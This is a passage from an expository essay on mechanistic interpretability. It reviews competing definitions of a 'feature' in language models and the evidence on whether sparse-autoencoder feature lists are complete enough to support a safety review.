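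Real activations never fit these formulas exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores to measure how closely they fit. The first is the smallest mutual information between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ over all rotations, which is the least that can be learned about one part from the other. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band whose width the researcher sets. By both scores, the weekday circle looked harder to split than typical groups of dictionary entries. The scores rank groups but don't provide the cutoff needed to decide which ones belong on a list of features.

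With this test they restate the superposition hypothesis. The activations for a text $t$ are a sum over irreducible features, each with a few dimensions of its own:

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \sum_i \mathbf{V}_i\,\mathbf{f}_i(t)$$

The columns of each matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ span the feature's own small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another. If this were true, a model would have something close to a definite set of features. But the test for irreducibility depends on the distribution of inputs, which depends on the texts the analyst picks. Latitude and longitude are independent only if the places in those texts are spread out suitably. In texts about towns along a curved coastline, you could infer a good deal about either coordinate from the other, and the same model would then have one irreducible feature instead of two.

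Olah discussed these results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that his team's earlier definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He cares mainly about linearity, which means that features combine by addition and that scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature more intense. A circle of weekdays can satisfy both conditions. Each point on the circle then defines a ray from the origin, along which the intensity changes but the meaning doesn't.

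This wider notion makes counting harder. If each ray is a feature, the circle contains infinitely many, and Olah notes that none of them is privileged. A few one-dimensional features could also describe the circle by serving as coordinates. Olah suggests that treating the circle as one multidimensional feature is more natural if the representation is continuous. He gives a possible test for continuity, which is whether the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday.

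Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran an experiment very close to this on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences that named one of 22 clock hours and one of the seven days, and recorded the activations at the name of the day. The model stored the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, late hours moved a day towards the next one by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

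Gupta and colleagues then pushed the activations halfway towards a neighbouring day. In sentences about events such as trains departing, this changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push outside the circle, along the direction that separated late from early, changed it by one to two hours. Small changes to the activations also had little effect on later layers when made near a weekday's position, but much more when made between two weekdays. They therefore favour seven separate states over a continuous ring. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the positions a model uses, and that a concept with seven values is the most likely kind to form seven clusters, so colours might behave differently.

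Their result has an odd consequence for the definition that Engels and colleagues gave. Read literally, the definition would make a continuous ring one irreducible feature but seven exact points on the same ring reducible. If all days are equally common, a line through two of the points contains two sevenths of the inputs and the rest lie off it, which meets the formula for a mixture. Real activations form blurred clusters, so whether they count as reducible depends on the cutoff.

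A model also doesn't necessarily calculate with a circle found in its activations. Engels and colleagues reported, based on interventions, that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles as basic units when they work out sums with days and months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the later Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. The model adds six and eight in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12. The two findings concern different models and can both be right, since a circle may hold the month before and after the sum. But for Llama-3.1-8B, a list containing only the circle of months would leave out the calculation.

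It is also hard to recognise a curved feature from a list of straight directions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes three ways a dictionary can rebuild a curved shape: with a separate entry for every point, with a few entries that act as coordinates, or, in between, with entries that cover overlapping regions. Goodfire found the third in real models. One entry covered cold weather and another extreme heat, and both belonged to a single curve for temperature. Each label correctly described part of the curve, but the temperature variable was spread over many entries.

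Olah considered also requiring that the next layer be able to read a feature's intensity with a weighted sum, give or take some noise, but he wasn't sure that this condition belonged in his definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the condition would make a difference, because a layer can store features linearly, as a sum of directions, without all of them being linearly readable in this way. A list of the features that a layer stores may therefore be longer than a list of those the next layer can read in a single step.

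### The shortest description

*Interpretability as Compression* uses minimum description length to choose between lists. To transmit a layer's activations, you send a code $z$ for each input, which gives the active entries and their strengths, and a decoder, which turns codes back into activations. The description length is the sum of the two:

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

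The best dictionary is the one that makes $DL$ smallest while keeping the reconstruction error below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Its entries would be the features. With a lot of data the first term dominates, because you send the decoder only once. For each input, that term is roughly at most

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active entries, $D$ the number of entries in the dictionary and $B$ the number of bits used for each strength. The figure of 1,405 bits per token for GPT-2 comes from this formula, with 65 active entries out of 25,000 at 7 bits each: $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$.

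The formula gives a longer description when the dictionary is very small or very large. A small dictionary needs many active entries to reach the same accuracy, which makes $L_0$ large, while a huge one needs few but takes more bits to identify them. The researchers tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with equal reconstruction error. The entries were small fragments of digits when many were active at once, and looked like whole digits from the collection when very few were. The dictionary with the shortest description fell in between, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Most people would probably choose strokes too, which is good evidence for the principle.

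It also gives a definite answer about when to merge two features, but the answer depends on the data. For example, if two properties, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs, one dictionary could have an entry for each, and another could have three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together. The better dictionary is the one whose entries have the lower total entropy, where an entry's entropy is the average number of bits per input needed to record whether it is active. The two-entry dictionary needs 0.94 bits however often A and B occur together. If they are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs and the three-entry dictionary needs 0.95 bits, so the two-entry dictionary is slightly better. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, the three-entry dictionary is better because it needs only 0.69 bits. The model's weights could be the same in both cases, with only the input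 text differing.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also a choice, and the description can leave out anything too small or too rare to push the error above it. A short description also need not be readable. *Interpretability as Compression* therefore adds a requirement called independent additivity, under which the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations, as "big", "blue" and "ball" add up to a big blue ball. Without this, a reader would have to study the features in combination.

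### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make an objection that applies to every method of finding features from a layer's activations alone, including the shortest description. They distinguish features of the activations, which explain statistical patterns in a layer's numbers, from features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. They suggest making the first idea precise with the shortest description of the activations, and the second with the decomposition that makes the whole network's graph of causes and effects as simple as possible.

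A dictionary can describe structure that the model doesn't use, because activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a model takes in two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve. The activations will then lie on a curve too, and a good dictionary will describe that curve even though no part of the model uses it.

An extra entry of this kind wastes a reviewer's time but hides nothing. The example of a layer that squares a number is more worrying. Ten neurons each compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$ with different values of $a$ and $b$, and the next set of weights, $w$, combines their outputs into an approximation of $x^2$. The rest of the network receives only this weighted sum, so changing the activations along the direction $w$ affects later computation, while changing them along the nine directions perpendicular to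 $w$ has no effect. But a dictionary is trained on the activations, and $w$ is in the weights, so the dictionary will probably return several directions, none of which is $w$. Such a list could reconstruct the activations perfectly and still omit the one quantity that the rest of the network uses.

In a real network the subspaces would overlap. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, with ten neurons contributing to each. The directions in a dictionary would then cluster around particular tasks, so they might look meaningful without matching what later layers read.

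Commenters on the post replied that researchers can check an entry by changing it and watching the output. One added that an entry for "red square" still reveals that the model represents red things and squares, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. The authors answered that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which also contain all the information, and that the whole job of a decomposition is to work out from later computations which combinations matter. They agreed that their argument was not conclusive. The commenters seem to have the stronger argument if the goal is to learn what a model knows about. But a certificate needs the features that the model computes with, and for that purpose the authors' argument is hard to answer.

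An Alignment Forum post subtitled *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* draws a similar line. It separates true computational primitives from properties of the input that a model represents and that researchers can manipulate to change its behaviour sensibly. The author knew of definite examples of the first kind only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. Even in such a model, the author at one point thought that a small network multiplied two numbers by approximating $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtracting to get $xy$, but later work found that it was approximating a trigonometric integral.

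### Components of the weights

If activations lack the necessary information, an alternative is to decompose the weights, which contain everything the model has learned to do. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the first methods. One of them, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and splits it into components that add up to the original, with only a few active on each input. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a great deal of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced this requirement by working with much smaller pieces and training a function to estimate how much each piece matters on each input.

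Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a small but complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

$$W^l = \Delta^l + \sum_c \vec{U}^l_c\,(\vec{V}^l_c)^{\top}$$

Each term of the sum is a subcomponent, a matrix that reads the activations along one direction, $\vec{V}^l_c$, and writes along another, $\vec{U}^l_c$. The remainder $\Delta^l$ makes the total exact. Subcomponents that work together can be grouped into larger components.

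Bushnaq and colleagues list four properties that would make components good candidates for a network's mechanisms, instead of giving a definition. The components add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible matter on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. The fourth property is that, on any input, every set of components that includes the ones that matter is enough to produce the model's output.

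The last property is the strictest. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under a weaker test. But removing only one changes the output, so both count as important under the stricter test. Trying every combination is infeasible, so the method tries random ones and also searches for the partial removals that change the output most.

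The model has 67 million parameters in four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 mattered at each position in a text. With all subcomponents switched on and $\Delta$ left out, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had 82% of the way through its training. Removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents lowered this figure to 27%.

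Results were worse when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging removals. They measured the damage by the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when the predictions match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. But a certificate would rely on the claim that all other components are irrelevant on a given input, and this claim fails badly at 160 steps.

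This candidate goes furthest towards coverage. The pieces add up exactly to the matrices they came from, although the decomposition omits the embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back. Whether it meets the other demands remains open. Treating the whole model as a single component would satisfy every requirement except simplicity, so the measure of simplicity matters a great deal, and Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that theirs is the best. Their loss has five terms with adjustable weights. They also say that they did not tune the grouping of subcomponents very carefully, so the groups they report may not be the best. However, they report less feature splitting than in comparable methods that work on activations.

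A list of weight components would also change what the certificate covers, because the list contains mechanisms rather than the properties they deal with. One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post pointed out that nobody can judge a classifier that separates A from B without knowing what A and B are, no matter how well they know its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues label their subcomponents by looking at the inputs on which each one matters, and most seem to have coherent labels. In a footnote, they remark that one would first have to accept the philosophical claim that true mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

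### Natural latents

The remaining candidate starts from the world rather than the network. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two minds must share a concept even if they have different ontologies, meaning different basic concepts for dividing up the world. In their setup, Alice and Bob each have a statistical model of the same two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The two models make the same predictions but may explain the observations with quite different hidden variables, or latents.

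A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once you know $\Lambda$, so it accounts for everything that links them. Redundancy means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda], \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. You can measure it in any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn practically nothing about one portion from the detailed state of another some distance away.

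Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Roughly, this is because a redundant latent is something $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, and whatever they share has to pass through the mediator. If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of any latent Bob uses that explains the link between the observations. If Bob's latent is natural too, each is a function of the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a function of every latent that mediates, it must be redundant. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each trivially mediate, so Bob could use either as his latent. Alice's must then be computable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

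The results also hold with small errors. In one example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and notes which side came up more often. The second batch predicts the majority in the first to within about 0.06 bits on average, which implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

No other candidate has such a clear rule for when two features are the same, and the rule holds between a human and a machine as well as between two machines. But it applies only after Alice and Bob have agreed on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. It also doesn't determine how finely to divide a list of features. If two photographs of one object share nothing except its colour and shape, the natural latent is colour and shape together. The theorem applies equally whether this is written as six features or nine, because each version determines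 the other.

The larger problem is that natural latents may not cover everything a model uses. Wentworth and Lorell say that for many distributions no natural latent exists, even approximately. A model may also use variables that are not natural, and the theorems don't rule out that some of these are dangerous. Where a natural latent does exist, the theorems guarantee that Bob's latents determine it, but they don't show where it is in a network's activations or how complicated a function is needed to extract it.

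The paper identifies no natural latent in a trained network. Its worked examples are gases, dice, coins and simple random processes. It does cite the success of sparse autoencoders and evidence that different networks converge on similar internal representations. One would expect this if networks tend to learn natural latents, but it could have other causes, such as similar training data.

### The candidates compared

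None of these definitions meets all four demands. The table also has a column for labels, because a plain list of neurons meets the four demands but is still unreadable.

| A feature is ... | Settles what counts? | Settles when two are the same? | Free of the analyst's choices? | Covers all that drives behaviour? | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | No, admits every mixture | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the list is endless | Mostly not |
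| a property people can understand | Vaguely | Vaguely | No, depends on the reader | No | Yes |
| a property that gets a neuron in a large enough network | In principle | In principle | Partly; depends on which networks one trains | No | Not always |
| a dictionary entry | Yes | Only within one dictionary | No | No, leaves a reconstruction error | Often |
| an irreducible feature of one or more dimensions | Yes in theory, by degrees in practice | Partly | No; depends on texts and cutoffs | Only if the revised superposition hypothesis is true | Often |
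| an entry in the shortest description | Yes, once data and tolerance are fixed | Partly; ties are possible | No | Only up to the tolerance | Not guaranteed |
| a component of the weights | Partly; no agreed measure of simplicity | Not settled | No | Yes, for the matrices included | Often |
| a natural latent | Yes | Yes, up to relabelling | No; depends on how one divides the observations | No | Not guaranteed |

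## How much of a model do today's feature lists capture?

Most existing feature lists for large language models are dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. Some measurements show that these dictionaries are incomplete. Others show that the entries change with the method used to produce them, which makes it unclear what a complete list would contain.

### Running a model on its reconstruction

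One direct test is to replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction while the model runs. If the dictionary left out something important, the model's predictions get worse. Cunningham and colleagues did this in 2023 with just layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small model, and its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means the model became as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, up from 25.

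The next year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried the same thing on GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they trained a dictionary with 16 million entries for a layer five sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced that layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

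Earlier papers instead measured how much worse the model performs when the layer's activations are set to zero, then calculated how much of that decline the reconstruction avoids. By this measure, the same GPT-4 dictionary looks almost perfect, at 98.2%. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with computing power because zeroing the layer harms performance so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Neither figure measures the percentage of the model's features that the dictionary contains.

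In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic made three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in public use. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 entries active on an average token. But 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million entries were working. Gao and colleagues used a different training method that left only 7% of the entries in their largest dictionary dead.

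Both models have long been superseded. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, still cites both projects among the work that scaled up dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that, among models related to GPT-4, larger ones needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so a dictionary of 16 or 34 million entries would probably capture less of a current model.

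### Looking up concepts the model knows

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet clearly had information about had their own entries. They gave the model a prompt containing the concept and took the five entries most active on the last token. Claude then described what activated each entry, and a person judged whether any description specifically matched the concept.

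Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had an entry depended largely on how often it came up. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared the results with how often each word occurred in text similar to the training data. A concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries, which for the largest dictionary is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need around a billion working entries to have an even chance of containing a dedicated entry for something mentioned once in a billion tokens.

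A dictionary may still capture a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. Such a combination might also represent a borough that has no entry. If every concept the model can name is a feature, the dictionary lacks features for about 40% of the boroughs. But if features are simpler parts from which the model builds its concepts, the test doesn't measure how many are missing.

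Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would recognise a complete set, or whether it was right to think in terms of one. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also suspected that models spread many features over several layers. A dictionary for one layer cannot properly describe a feature that the model finishes computing only in later layers.

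### The error that remains as dictionaries grow

If missing entries were the whole problem, longer dictionaries would eventually solve it. Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries fell with the number of entries $n$, for a fixed number $k$ of entries active at once. The formula that fitted best has two parts:

$$\text{error} = A(n,k) + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

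The error is a fraction of the variance in the activations. The term $A(n,k)$ shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the second term does not depend on $n$, so it sets a floor on the error. This floor is about 20% of the variance with 32 active entries and about 18% with 128. Gao and colleagues had not expected it. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that is very hard for a dictionary to capture.

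If the floor were only noise that the model ignores, a list of features could leave it out safely. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what the error consists of, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They split the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + e$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activations, and $e$ is the part of the error left over. If the dictionary merely lacks some features, and the model stores these as directions nearly at right angles to the others, then weighted sums of the activations could pick them out, so they should appear in $Bx$. Across the dictionaries, $Bx$ accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error, and typically about half.

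The remainder $e$ is more troubling for anyone who wants a complete list of directions. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, $e$ stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries stayed the same. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. When Engels and colleagues searched for a better combination of existing entries for each input, the total error fell by 3 to 5%, but $e$ hardly changed.

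They also trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error and found small differences. The one trained on $e$ left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on $Bx$, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. For safety, it matters more that both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so $e$ is not harmless noise.

This is some of the best evidence that a list of directions would leave things out no matter how long it got. But it relies on extrapolating a trend, and in the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, $e$ shrank somewhat in larger dictionaries. Some of $e$ may also come from how the autoencoder works, since the reconstruction predicted half of $e$ in the dictionary they tested. Dictionaries for the preceding layer's components predicted between 4% and 14% of $e$, so a description that covers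 several layers might recover a little more.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

A dictionary may use the wrong features even for the part of the activations it does rebuild. To test this, researchers need data whose features they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries.

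The four designs differ mainly in how they decide which entries are active. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does the same for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka trains nested groups of entries, and the smaller groups have to rebuild the activations without the rest of the entries.

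When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary.

In real text some features are far more common than others, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which the most common features occurred about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The experimenters had chosen the features themselves, so the lists were certainly incomplete, but the reconstruction error was a poor guide to how incomplete they were.

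The 71% is close to the figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's dictionaries found a similar share of features. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real features, which are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

TopK's success also depended on the experimenters knowing the right setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with $k$ set to 20 and only 23.4% with $k$ set to 50. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real language model, and the number may well vary between inputs.

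### Do lists converge as they grow?

No one has a correct list of a real model's features to compare against. Researchers could still have good grounds for calling a list complete if dictionaries converged as they grew, with later entries adding less and less until nothing was left to find. Anthropic's researchers suggested in 2023 that a large enough dictionary might converge on the "true features" in this way.

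Cunningham and colleagues looked for evidence of a single correct way to break activations into sparse parts by studying the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. If every activation vector were a sum of about 20 equally strong features, the error should fall steeply until the dictionary could use 20 entries at once, then level off, leaving a bend in the plot. They varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth curve. They took this as some evidence that no single correct breakdown exists, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments. The evidence is weak, because features of very different strengths could also produce a smooth curve.

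We can't define the complete list as whatever a dictionary of unlimited size would contain, either. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that a dictionary with infinitely many entries could have one for every possible direction, and so could reconstruct any activation with a single active entry. It would have no error and no structure, much like the dictionary with one entry for every text. The error floor in their formula therefore cannot hold for dictionaries of every size. Beyond some size, new entries must memorise activations instead of capturing features, and we can't tell from the error where that starts.

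Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to test whether an entry in a larger dictionary adds new information or repeats information from a smaller dictionary in a different form. They added the entry to the smaller dictionary. If the reconstruction improved, the entry was novel, meaning it captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information and was now counting it twice, so the new entry could replace its counterparts there.

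They applied this to dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they counted an entry as novel if the angle between it and every entry in the smaller dictionary was large enough. After exploring the data, they chose cutoffs of about 46 degrees for GPT-2 and 66 degrees for Gemma. They could then turn a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 entries into one of 12,288 in four stages, first adding novel entries and then swapping the others. Both steps improved the reconstruction on average.

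The novel entries show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Templeton and colleagues found the same in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the two larger dictionaries had a group of entries about earthquakes and the smallest had nothing similar nearby. Stitching can reveal gaps only by comparison with a larger dictionary, so it cannot show that the largest dictionary has no gaps.

The entries that could be swapped raise a different problem, because they show the larger dictionary dividing up material the smaller one already covers in a new way. One entry for San Francisco in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Leask and colleagues also found single entries in a larger dictionary that resembled several entries in a smaller one, as if "blue" and "square" had merged into "blue square". In such cases neither dictionary is necessarily missing anything,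 but they divide the material into different items, and a longer list won't show which division is right.

Curved features can also keep a dictionary growing. Suppose a model stores one variable as a circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with evenly spaced entries, using one at a time. With 8 entries, the reconstruction loses up to 15% of the squared length of the activations. With 16 it loses up to 4%, and with 32 up to 1%. Each doubling improves the reconstruction, but the dictionary still describes only one variable. Goodfire's temperature curve suggests that real dictionaries do something like this. A count of entries can therefore overstate how many features a dictionary has found, and an entry that counts as novel in a stitching test might only cover another part of a curve that was already represented.

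### Entries that absorb one another

An entry can also take over some of the cases that another entry should cover, which researchers call absorption. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with one entry for women's names and another for the name Lily. Both should be active on "Lily", but training favors using fewer entries, so the first entry may come to represent only women's names other than Lily.

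We can see why by using the same arithmetic as for the coloured shapes. Suppose that the model represents Lily as the sum of two directions of length one at right angles:

$$x = w_{\text{woman's name}} + w_{\text{Lily}}$$

If the dictionary contains exactly these two directions, both entries are active and the sparsity penalty is $2\alpha$. If its Lily entry instead points halfway between them, that entry can rebuild $x$ by itself, with a penalty of about $1.41\alpha$. The penalty for other women's names stays the same. The dictionary still has two entries and still rebuilds everything exactly, so neither the length of the list nor the reconstruction error shows that the Lily entry has changed.

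The natural label for the first entry is still "women's names", and it would pass most spot checks. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, information can be present even when the entry for it is inactive. A safety reviewer could face the same problem with an entry labelled "deception" that stays inactive on one kind of deception because a more specific entry has absorbed it. The list would be complete, but the "deception" label would be false, so the third premise of the certificate would fail.

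Peng and colleagues found some evidence of convergence, since most directions stayed stable as their dictionaries grew. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and their results show only that making sparse autoencoders larger is unlikely to find them. But as long as part of the list keeps changing, it's unclear what a complete list would contain.

### Do the entries belong to the model?

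Some readable entries in a feature list may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned to use. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers.

The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared each trained network with versions whose weights had been replaced with random numbers, and with the network as it was before training. As a control, it fed the trained network a fresh random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a description for each of 100 entries from each dictionary and used it to judge which tokens would activate that entry.

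In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control did little better than chance. The trained and random networks' scores differed more in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, because any one word or topic is rare, and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity. A sparse autoencoder can then find an entry for a word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

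Heap and colleagues did find a difference between entries from trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activated each one. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues accept that some entries from trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they object to average scores that don't distinguish these entries from the rest.

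Templeton and colleagues found an entry in Claude 3 Sonnet's feature list that is hard to explain as a response to words that tend to occur together. It was active on computer functions that add two numbers. It was also active on a function that only called an adding function, but not when the called function multiplied instead. When they forced the entry to a high value while the model processed a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model output 3, with an explanation that the function returned the sum.

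Changing an entry and watching the output provides strong evidence, but it can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, worked out by other researchers, in which a direction combines two parts. One part correlates with the concept but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but is normally dormant. Editing the combined direction carries a signal from the first part to the second, which changes the model's answer through a route the model never uses on its own. The evidence for the addition entry is more convincing because the entry's normal activity also fits the explanation, and the researchers estimated that it was among the ten entries that mattered most when the model ran code involving addition.

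### Dictionaries held close to random directions

Korznikov and colleagues challenged the standard tests further by limiting what the dictionary could learn. They worked mainly on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of 73,728 entries. In one version, the entries were random directions that never changed during training. In another, training could set only the directions and thresholds, while random weights determined which patterns each entry responded to. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each entry started at a random direction and had to stay within about 37 degrees of it.

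The soft-frozen dictionaries did nearly as well as normal ones. Their descriptions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal dictionaries, and their explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85. Single entries detected properties such as the sentiment of a text with an accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72. In a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, the soft-frozen dictionaries scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

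The dictionaries with completely fixed directions did worse on several tests and explained only 58% of the variance, so the results don't show that dictionaries are no better than chance. The soft-frozen entries could also turn up to 37 degrees from their starting directions, which is a lot of freedom in a layer with 2,304 dimensions. An entry at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen entry can therefore point towards a real feature far more closely than a random direction typically would. The results probably show that a dictionary can pass the tests with directions that are only partly right.

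That is still a serious problem for a list that people are supposed to check item by item. Most of each soft-frozen direction comes from its random starting point, so two training runs with different starting points would produce quite different lists with similar scores. A reviewer couldn't tell from the tests which list described the model's features, or whether either did. Korznikov and colleagues say their work is a criticism of these tests and not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They propose that new designs be required to beat the random versions by a clear margin.

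### Whether better designs help

Some of these faults may be specific to particular designs. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Matryoshka training counteracts absorption and the merging of features into compounds. The smallest group of entries has to rebuild the activations by itself, which works better with general entries such as "women's names" than with narrow exceptions. But in the artificial test with common and rare features, Matryoshka was one of the three designs that found only 7 to 9%. It recovered a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

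In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that no autoencoder design will find every feature, because each one builds in an assumption about how features are arranged. An entry in a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can single out a feature only if such a boundary separates that feature from the others. Suppose a model stores "mild", "moderate" and "severe" at increasing distances along one direction. A flat boundary can separate "mild" or "severe" from the other two, but no single boundary can separate "moderate" from both of the others.

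The entries in a TopK autoencoder compete, so their boundaries can have more complicated shapes, and the autoencoder can sometimes handle cases like this if the features differ in angle. But it uses the same number of entries for every input. That assumes all features have the same number of dimensions, which is false for a model that stores some features along a line and others in larger spaces.

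Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, on real activations with known categories and on natural datasets. The existing designs missed features that did not fit their assumptions. A new design, SpaDE, which allows for both curved boundaries and features of different dimensions, found some that the others had missed. The earlier lists were therefore incomplete, and a list that has stopped growing under one design may start growing again under another.

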